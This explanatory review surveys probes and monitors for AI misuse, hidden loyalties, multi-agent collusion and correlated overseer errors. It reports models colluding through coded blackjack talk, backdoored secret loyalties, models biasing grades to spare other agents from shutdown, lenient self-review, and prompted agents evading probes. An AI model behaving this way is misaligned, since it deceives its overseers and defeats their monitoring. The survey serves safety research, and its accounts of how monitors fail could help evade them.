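*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that Anthropic developed for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's probes read only what the user sends, whereas Anthropic's system also reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

This makes training harder, because the labels apply to whole exchanges while the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges might share the same harmless opening, with only one going on to give instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probability for the shared opening towards 50%, since half of the examples that start this way are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the opening could keep a low score without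 much penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token would not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

The probe reads activations from every layer of the model. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past safeguards, it missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

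If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, based on the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines their scores (before converting them into probabilities):

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the text classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In the tests, their scores agreed less closely than the scores of two text classifiers, and together they let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Activations therefore seem to contain useful information that a classifier reading only the text tends to miss.

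Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, the false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design that ran a single large classifier on every exchange.

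Recall can't be measured on real traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful requests went unflagged. Anthropic therefore had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The previous generation of classifiers had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, or about four per 198,000. The single large classifier had two in 226,000, so the new system may be no more robust than that one, though it needs much less compute.

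### When examples are scarce

Google and Anthropic had plenty of examples to train on, but when a new kind of misuse appears, a developer may know of only a handful. The developer can instead train a probe to detect something broader than the particular harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. The user in such a conversation might be malicious, or might be a patient who needs accurate medical advice. Because the probe doesn't have to identify an adversary, it could flag conversations for closer review for several kinds of risk.

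McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on conversations generated by the language model GPT-4o and tested them on other data, much of it from real conversations. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the computation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was good enough to act alone where false alarms would directly affect users.

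Adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved performance. Combining a probe with a language model also helped, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned to reproduce how it rates seriousness, though the researchers checked some of the labels and mostly agreed with them.

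Tyagi and Heimersheim studied how best to train probes with only one to ten positive examples. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives and hundreds or thousands of negatives. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the extra negatives raised recall by an average of 9 percentage points for spam emails and 3 points for dishonest answers. Doubling the number of positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Using generated examples to increase the number tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the style of those examples.

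This is encouraging for detecting misuse, since developers have plenty of harmless conversations to use as negatives. But spam is easy for a language model to recognise, and a novel attack may be harder. The extra negatives also slightly reduced recall when probes trained on spam emails were used to detect spam text messages.

### Models with a hidden loyalty

Misuse can also come from an employee of the company that builds a model, who might train it to secretly favour a politician or a foreign government. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish a simple backdoor, where a particular phrase triggers bad behaviour, from a sophisticated secret loyalty, where the model schemes in many situations on behalf of whoever it secretly serves. They thought models did not yet have the abilities needed for the sophisticated kind but might soon.

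Banerjee and Aarne focus particularly on executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. If the head of a company orders a hidden loyalty, it is no longer clear whose intentions count as the developer's. Hidden loyalties are therefore hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. A person is to blame, but the model carries out the plan, possibly against users who have asked for nothing harmful. A probe for malicious requests is of little use in detecting such a plan. Alignment audits, in which investigators look for aims that a model conceals, seem more suitable.

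*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high training scores in unintended ways and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the aim.

AuditBench contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but worsened results with those trained most strongly against confessing.

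One of the behaviours resembles a hidden loyalty to a company. The model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that used its internals helped. A tool that asked the model to write the user's side of the conversation did help, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

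A narrower loyalty can be much harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to encourage political violence and other extreme acts, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would help one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, compared with at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

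Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their inputs and outputs. Their five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor didn't know which politician the model served, even if the auditor knew about the extreme views. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and most of the others did worse.

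An auditor could try every plausible beneficiary, but with 200 beneficiaries, 50 possible conditions and 20 test conversations for each combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger did not test tools that read activations, leaving that for future work. Researchers have detected backdoors with simple probes, which is encouraging, but the mixed results in AuditBench suggest that a concealed loyalty may be harder to detect.

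Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying the conversations were in random samples of 100 from the training data. When one in eight training conversations promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating promoted it. When only one in 32 did, one of the three with the worst rating promoted it. These numbers are tiny, but a single genuine find could be enough to start an investigation.

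But a skilled insider might disguise the data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They therefore recommend combining audits of data and models with strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter and monitoring after release. Developers can also record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, to check that nobody has swapped the model since the audit. These protections have to apply to executives too, because even an excellent audit does little good if the person who installed the loyalty decides whether it takes place.

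### Updates, determined users and open weights

A probe can deteriorate even when users' behavior stays the same, because developers regularly update the model it reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the models the probes read. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

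The AUROC barely changed in any of these cases, because an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. Shire and Kim could fix it without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. The stored prompts need protection from insiders, because tampering with 1% of them made the probe miss nearly all harmful prompts.

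New kinds of input are harder to handle than updates, because resetting a threshold cannot make a probe use information it never learned to use. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard probe trained on one set of maths problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another set, even for the same model. A method that compares new activations with those of reference examples raised the AUROC to 0.75, which is still far from reliable.

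Malicious users also look for inputs that a probe fails to flag. When an AI system rewrote prompts to get past safeguards, the probe Google selected missed 42% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Anthropic's better results come from a different test on a different kind of harm, so they don't show that its design would have done better on these prompts. A user may also split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts across conversations, and a probe that checks each conversation separately may flag none of them.

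Finally, a probe is a separate program that someone has to run. Google can run one on every copy of Gemini it operates, and a company that hosts an openly available model for others can do the same. But a person who downloads a model's weights and runs them privately can leave the probe out, in which case even an accurate probe offers no protection against them.

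## Reading several models' internals to catch collusion

A misuse probe gives one score for one conversation. An operator running several agents gets a score from each and has to decide whether some of them are working together, usually without knowing which or how many to suspect. For example, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had meant to keep roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but about 700 of them coordinated, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*.

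Rose and colleagues therefore test the group as a whole. Their monitor has to detect whether any set of two or more agents is colluding. A group of n agents contains 2^n − n − 1 such sets, which is 11 for four agents, 247 for eight and more than a million for twenty.

### Why separate alarms are not enough

The simplest monitor puts a probe on every agent and raises an alarm if any score passes a threshold. Suppose each probe has a false-alarm rate of 1% and the scores of honest agents are independent. The chance that a group of eight honest agents triggers at least one alarm is

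1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 7.7%

If each agent's probe independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm among a hundred agents is 63%. For eight agents, the operator can keep that chance to 1% by allowing each probe only about one false alarm in 800, but the probes will then catch only colluders with much more extreme scores.

This rule also misses evidence that appears only when scores are compared. Suppose two of the eight agents score in the top 1% for honest agents. Neither may reach the stricter threshold, but at least two of eight honest agents would score that high only about 0.27% of the time, so the pair deserves a closer look.

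These figures assume that the agents' scores are independent, which is doubtful when the agents read the same conversation. A tense argument might raise every agent's score. False alarms would then cluster in fewer groups, and two high scores would be a weaker sign of collusion. Rose and colleagues also assume independence when they derive their tests, and they acknowledge that it generally doesn't hold.

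### Testing every possible group

HELIOS, the framework that Rose and colleagues propose, treats the probes as sensors and combines their scores in a statistical test. For each possible group G, the monitor can compute a likelihood ratio:

Λ(G) = probability of the scores if G is colluding / probability of the scores if nobody is

If we knew which group to suspect and how the scores are distributed in both cases, no test with the same false-alarm rate would catch more collusion than one based on this ratio. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics.

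In practice, the group to suspect is unknown. The generalised likelihood-ratio test uses the group that best fits the scores, so it raises an alarm when the largest Λ(G) passes a threshold. If the amount by which collusion raises a score is also unknown, the test uses the best-fitting value for that too. The alternative is to average Λ(G) over all groups, perhaps giving more weight to those that seem more likely to collude.

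These tests can disagree. Suppose the four agents in a committee have scores that are 6, 4, 0.5 and 0.2 times as likely if the agent is colluding as if it is honest. If the scores are independent, Λ(G) is the product of the members' ratios, so the group made up of the first two agents has the highest value, 24. In a second committee with ratios of 24, 1, 1 and 1, the highest value is also 24, so the generalised test gives the same result for both. But the average over all 11 groups is 4.7 for the first committee and 15.6 for the second, because all seven groups that include the agent with the ratio of 24 have a value of 24.

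Rose and colleagues doubt that any test could be best against every group. Adding up one pair's scores may be the best way to detect that pair, but it would be a poor way to detect a different pair. The best test also depends on how often and how strongly collusion affects the scores. An agent's highest score over time is the most informative if it colludes rarely but with a large effect on its score, while its total score is better if it colludes almost constantly with a small effect.

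In practice, they compared five simpler methods:

- Peak Suspicion uses the highest score in the group.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.
- The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier trained on the average and spread of the scores.
- Sorted Concatenation is a classifier trained on all the agents' activations, arranged in order of their scores.

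Under simplifying assumptions, Peak Suspicion and Deception Split are generalised likelihood-ratio tests. Peak Suspicion is for collusion that raises one agent's score, and Deception Split is for collusion that raises exactly two out of four. If the scores are 5, 4, 1 and 0, Deception Split gives 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. If an unfamiliar topic adds 2 points to every score, the result is still 4, whereas Peak Suspicion rises from 5 to 7 and may cause a false alarm. But if all four agents collude and score 5, Deception Split gives 0.

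### NARCBench and hidden messages

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test these methods in three settings. In the first, Core, four agents on a committee choose between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In half the runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option. The pair first agree on a plan in private, then all four agents discuss the case for three rounds and vote. The 50 scenarios come from 17 fields, including medicine, finance and the military.

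The second setting, Transfer, has six kinds of group work, including code review, stock analysis and news reporting. The colluders may approve a colleague's faulty code or gradually slant an article. Honest colleagues often catch the faulty code, but these runs still count as collusion because the detector is supposed to detect the attempt.

The third setting, Stego, is named after steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. It has 20 blackjack sessions with a pair of colluders and 20 without. One colluder tracks the cards and uses casual table talk to signal when the odds are good, and the other adjusts its bets. Each pair invents its own code beforehand, so a monitor cannot learn a fixed list of suspicious phrases.

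Hidden messages worry researchers because monitors usually read what agents write. Rose and colleagues cite earlier work in which badly chosen training rewards led models to develop simple hidden signals without being told to. Rewording the agents' messages, a common countermeasure, did not always stop these signals.

The table gives the AUROC of whichever of the five methods did best, using probes trained only on Core.

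| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

These figures overstate what an operator could expect, because an operator would have to choose a method before seeing the results. Deception Split was the best method on Transfer with Qwen, but with GPT-OSS its AUROC on the blackjack games was only 0.40, worse than guessing. Activation Alignment reached 0.99 on those games but only 0.48 on Transfer with Qwen.

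Monitors that read the table talk had mixed success. Qwen3-32B caught one of the 20 colluding pairs. Claude Sonnet 5, asked to look for anything suspicious, flagged all 40 sessions. After it received a description of the threat and examples of card counting, it classified every session correctly, so the text contained enough evidence for a strong monitor that had been told what to look for. When Claude instead received examples from Core, the setting the probes were trained on, it caught 11 of the 20 pairs with no false alarms. The probes' advantage in this test was that they didn't need examples of the new kind of collusion.

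The results on Transfer look weaker at a strict threshold. With Llama, the best method caught 38% of the collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate. This figure is very uncertain because Transfer has only 36 honest runs.

Rose and colleagues suggest collecting evidence over several rounds. In one method they describe, the monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each round by a multiplier that is larger when the scores look more suspicious. The multiplier is designed to average at most 1 when nobody is colluding, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The chance that an honest group's total ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often the monitor checks. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this on a large scale.

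Collusion can also be harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, the best AUROC on Transfer was 0.64, compared with 0.88 for four agents. On the blackjack games, it stayed at 1.00.

In their own committee experiments, Mohsin and Rahman found that Deception Split worked best with two colluders and failed when there were more. A version of the generalised likelihood-ratio test that allows groups of any size did much better, as did using the highest score. With two to seven colluders, these two methods caught 82% to 95% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The choice of method can therefore matter a great deal, but even the best one depends on what the probes have learned to detect.

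### Collusion without instructions

All the colluders in NARCBench have instructions to collude. To see whether the probes also detect collusion that arises without such instructions, Rose and colleagues borrowed an experiment in which two agents repeatedly approve or reject each other's work. A software fault limits the length of their messages, so neither can send enough for the other to check properly, but some agents approve the work anyway.

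Rose and colleagues ran 480 rounds with Qwen3 and counted 229 as collusive. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' explanations and found only two of these rounds in which an agent openly stated that it was coordinating. Sorted Concatenation, the best of the five detection methods, had an AUROC of 0.73. Activation Alignment reached 0.64, and the other three were no better than guessing.

It is unclear how many of the 229 rounds really involved collusion. A round was labelled as collusion if at least one agent colluded, although the paper's definition requires a group of at least two. Rose and colleagues also say that some agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded. A probe trained on deliberate collusion should not flag an agent that approves work out of carelessness, so mislabelled rounds may partly explain the low scores.

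Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on episodes released by the original experiment's designers. The probe's AUROC was 0.50. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. The two teams used different episodes of the same kind of task, and whether the text revealed the collusion may depend on the model or details of the setup.

Rose and colleagues also tried to recreate part of the Hugging Face incident, using a shared message board where one agent could ask others for help with an exploit. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but with so few examples this is very weak evidence of how well they work.

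### The instruction or the decision?

A colluder in NARCBench has a secret instruction and acts on it, so a probe can identify the colluder by detecting either the instruction or the collusion. Rose and colleagues tried to rule out simple shortcuts by varying the wording of the instructions and the names of the agents. They also trained a second probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as expected. But no honest agent had a secret instruction, so this check cannot show whether the original probe was detecting the instruction.

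Mohsin and Rahman designed their experiments to separate these explanations. They first looked at a different shortcut, the vote itself. A rule that flags a committee whenever anyone votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, without using any model's internals, but it caught nothing before the vote. Language models that read the discussion scored 0.97 when they could see the votes and 0.67 when they couldn't.

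Mohsin and Rahman write that the Core setting of NARCBench has the same weakness, but it is hard to tell whether this applies to the current version. Rose and colleagues now describe averaging activations over the three discussion rounds before the vote, although another passage in their paper places the measurement at the final vote. Mohsin and Rahman reproduced the AUROC of 1.00 by running the released code on the released Qwen activations, but they don't say which version they used. The votes also affect the results because Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 of 50 runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination. Mohsin and Rahman scored all 1,000 attempts, including the 588 that failed.

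The more serious problem is that the published probe could not distinguish colluders from agents that received the instruction and refused, as the opening section described. An obvious remedy is to include refusers in the training data as harmless examples. This seemed to work, and the new probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. Before the vote, it caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 6% for a probe trained by the published method on the same data.

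But the refusers' prompts contained an extra note saying that they had decided against colluding, so a probe could spot them by the note without detecting the decision itself. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the text and ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

The fall was smaller in three further tests, to 0.75 on a code-review task and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two other models on the committee task. The probe may also have done worse partly because the text was unlike anything in its training data. These results suggest that the instruction provided most of the signal.

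Other tests support the same conclusion. When agents were told to collude but made no private deal and did not vote for the target, the probe still flagged 59% of episodes. It flagged 90% of episodes in which the colluders acted and 5% of those in which agents refused. During live discussions, the alarm usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived.

Another type of probe has the same problem. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published detector that compares an agent's activations with those from normal messages. It flagged 88% of agents that colluded and 85% of agents that refused to collude. It also flagged 76% of agents asked to coordinate honestly, but only 19% of ordinary honest agents.

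This makes the blackjack result harder to interpret. The colluders' prompts described them as members of a secret card-counting team, and the model processed those prompts when the researchers recorded its activations. The probes may have detected the secret role rather than the hidden signals. A test with agents that knew the code but refused to use it could help show which, but neither research team ran one.

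### Detecting the decision itself

Mohsin and Rahman trained their decision probe on agents that had the same prompt and chose freely whether to collude. The table compares it with the instruction probe, which was trained with refusers as harmless examples.

| Test | Instruction probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, full text (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders against refusers, instruction removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
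| Agents free to choose, joined against refused (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Collusion attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The AUROC figures are for individual agents, while the last row is for whole committees before the vote, with the instruction still in the text. The first version of the decision probe caught only 19% of attempts. Adding more kinds of harmless examples to its training raised this to the reported 45%, but adding more agents that had joined the scheme hardly helped.

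Most of the decision probe's worst false alarms were on agents that coordinated for honest reasons. It seems to detect private agreement more than intent to deceive the committee. This would be a serious drawback in a company whose agents are supposed to work together.

An agent can also have a harmful goal without any instruction in its prompt, for example because someone has tampered with its training. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by further training a model on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed. They trained a control version on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. In new scenarios, all versions received the same honest prompt. The agents trained on colluders' replies voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time in a pilot, while the control version and the original model never did.

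The instruction probe separated the tampered agents from the control version with an AUROC of 0.995. There was no instruction to detect, so the probe was almost certainly picking up something else. At its original threshold, it flagged every committee with tampered agents, but also 21% of those with the control version. The decision probe had no false alarms, but it caught only 14% of the committees with tampered agents. Both probes would need new thresholds before an operator could rely on them.

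The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected traces of how the colluders' replies were written rather than a goal. Still, it scored far better than two classifiers that used only the agents' public messages and had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.81.

Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the instruction probe mostly detects an active goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. This would explain why the probe flags both tampered agents and agents that have an instruction but don't act on it. It also fits an experiment in which the researchers erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations. Successful collusion fell from 41% to 26% of attempts, while erasing a random direction did not reduce it. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude.

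Such a probe is mainly useful when the operator cannot read the agents' instructions, since otherwise checking the text is simpler. One of the group tests identified the colluders almost perfectly, but in this experiment that mostly meant identifying which agents had the instruction.

### How many alarms would be real

Collusion is probably rare. Suppose an operator checks 100,000 episodes, of which 100 involve collusion. With the decision probe's recall of 45% and a 1% false-alarm rate, the result is

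true alarms: 0.45 × 100 = 45

false alarms: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

Only about one alarm in 23 is real, and the probe misses 55 cases. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probe's recall is 24%, so the operator gets 24 true alarms and about 100 false ones. At the same rate, the instruction probe gives 70 true alarms and the same number of false ones, but it may also flag agents that received an instruction and did not act on it.

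The actual number of false alarms depends on what the honest agents are doing. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, almost a third of the harmless episodes involved honest coordination, which is especially likely to confuse the decision probe. The false-alarm rate also rose when they applied the instruction probe and its 1% threshold to a different task, to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. In the example, 4.0% would mean almost 4,000 false alarms. The operator can fix this by resetting the threshold on harmless examples, as after a model update.

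Agents that try to avoid detection are harder to catch. The instruction probe with the generalised likelihood-ratio test normally caught 87% of attempts. This fell to 71% when the agents knew about the monitor and to 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it. Setting a new threshold recovered much of the loss. But these agents were only following a prompt, and agents trained to evade a probe might be much better at it.

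An operator could send the 1,044 flagged episodes to a more expensive monitor, as Google and Anthropic do with suspicious prompts. But a monitor that read only the public discussion would often have too little evidence. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman gave a classifier the option every agent had supported in every round, and it caught none of these attempts. Overall, it caught 5% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The second monitor would also need access to private messages, instructions or other records.

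### When the agents belong to different companies

These methods need access to every agent's activations while it runs. Rose and colleagues point out that a company has this access when it runs all the agents itself, as does anyone who runs openly available models. Outside evaluators often get it for tests before release. But a customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally sees only the text, so the provider would have to run the probe.

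Suppose a buyer's agent from one company negotiates with sellers' agents from two others. Each company could run a probe on its own model, but none could compute a score for the whole group alone. To do that, they would have to recognise that their agents were in the same conversation and send their results to someone they all trusted. They would also have to agree on who could stop the negotiation after an alarm.

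How much companies would have to share depends on the method. Peak Suspicion and Deception Split need only one number per agent, which reveals much less than the activations. These scores would have to be comparable across models, so each company might report how far an agent's score is above the average for its own honest agents. It would need to recalibrate after every model update.

Activation Alignment and Sorted Concatenation need the full activations, which companies may be unwilling to share. There is also a technical obstacle, because different models represent information differently and their activations may not have the same length. When Rose and colleagues applied probes trained on Qwen to a GPT-OSS model, they had to cut the activations to a common length, because Qwen's contained 5,120 numbers and GPT-OSS's contained 2,880. They described the results as exploratory.

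The main experiments avoided this difficulty by using the same model for every agent in a group, and they gave one monitor access to all of them. If one company refuses to take part, the others can still check their own agents, but Deception Split cannot compare those agents with one whose score is missing.

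## Using AI systems to oversee AI systems that may share their faults

A company that cannot read a model's activations can still read what the model writes and have a second AI system check it. Scalable oversight relies on such checks even when only one system needs supervision. One model does the work, others criticise or judge it, and a person acts on the result. The overseers and the system they oversee therefore already form a group of agents that can collude or make the same mistakes.

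### Debate, critique and recursive assistance

Debate rewards whichever of two opposing models convinces the judge, so the debaters don't have to be inherently honest. But each must prioritize winning over helping its opponent fool the judge. The method also assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, and that assumption fails if both debaters overlook the same error.

AI critique is simpler, because one model answers and another only looks for faults. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, turned it into a training game, which they also call debate. One copy of a Gemini model, Alice, solves a maths problem, and another copy, Bob, criticises the solution. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If r is the share of votes for Alice, then

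Alice's reward = r

Bob's reward = 1 − r

If Alice wins six of the eight votes, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Without such a reward, critique depends on the critic's diligence and honesty, as it does when agents at work review each other's code.

Recursive assistance is for tasks too large for a person to judge as a whole. In one version, iterated amplification, which Dung and Mai (2025) describe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a person splits a task into easier parts and AI systems solve them. Developers then train the systems to do the whole task, and the person uses the improved systems on something harder. No participant is assigned to oppose another, so the method depends on the AI systems being honest about their own parts. It also depends on errors not being spread so thinly across the parts that each part looks fine.

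### What a second and third opinion are worth

Suppose three overseers check the same work, each misses 10% of faults, and one objection is enough to stop the work. If their errors are independent, the share of faults that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If three overseers each miss 10% of faults and all miss the same ones, together they still miss 10%, so the second and third add nothing. Real overseers fall somewhere between this case and fully independent misses. If all three share a blind spot that covers 5% of faults and their other misses are independent, together they miss slightly more than 5%. Adding more overseers with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 5%.

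Researchers usually measure the overlap as an error correlation, which is 0 if two overseers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. If each misses a share p of the faults and the correlation is ρ, then

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two overseers each miss 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both when their misses are uncorrelated, about 6% when the correlation is 0.56, and 10% when it is 1.

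### How alike the mistakes are

The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, leading models from three companies, pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors overlapped heavily. A standard formula converts the average correlation among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

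n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For these three judges, it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. In a simulation where each model kept its own pattern of errors but erred independently of the others, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

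Using better models doesn't solve the problem, because the errors of more accurate models tend to be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models.

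Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If a key is wrong, good judges all appear to get that item wrong, and such items make up a larger share of the errors for a model that is right 92% of the time than for a less accurate one. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation, but they tested this on weaker judges, which made many more real errors.

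Forecasting avoids the problem of answer keys because forecasts can be checked against what happened. On 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

### Overseers that go easy on what they judge

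An overseer that shares a model's mistakes will tend to approve them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% right against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

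Models can also be lenient towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output than when it appeared in a fresh conversation as something the user had supplied. In one coding test, the AUROC for telling working code from broken code fell from 0.99 in a fresh conversation to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply. In another, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code that they had written after reading malicious instructions hidden in a file.

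Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had actually just produced the action, so a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples may overestimate how well it works. Moving the check to a fresh conversation is an easy remedy, but it won't prevent mistakes the model would make in any conversation.

Protection of another model is more worrying, because the overseer may do it knowingly. Potter and colleagues (2026) reported that some models resist the shutdown of other agents, particularly agents they have worked well with. *Peer preservation in LLMs* independently repeated their tests on five models. In one test, a model marks 20 answers by another agent. The answers deserve to fail, but the agent's operator will retire it if its score is too low. The model also reads a record of its past work with the agent,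 which includes a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

The models biased their evaluations in the agent's favour, and more so when the record was good. The samples were large enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. In four models, the replication found no significant difference when the colleague was a human employee at risk of being fired. The behaviour therefore doesn't look like loyalty to other AI systems, but it still makes a model an unreliable examiner. It also requires no agreement between the two agents, so a monitor that looks for secret messages would find none. Reading the examiner's reasoning might work better. In 99% of cases where Kimi K2.5 protected another agent, it noted the conflict with its instructions and justified the decision in its written reasoning.

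### Agents that review each other's work

Overseers can fail even without shared blind spots or favouritism. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and much smaller for the remaining two.

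Srinivasan and colleagues then required each coder to get a reviewer's approval before finishing. They tried giving the reviewing to dedicated reviewers, to other coders and to the manager. In another version, they told reviewers to test how each piece of work affected the safety of the whole system. None of these changes reliably closed the gap.

The same model did much better alone, so shared blind spots cannot be the main reason for the group's failures. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to agents keeping to their assigned parts and leaving problems elsewhere to others. The most reliable approach combined a written safety specification with one agent that had the authority to fix any part of the program. A reviewer may therefore need a clear duty and the power to act on faults, as well as the ability to see them.

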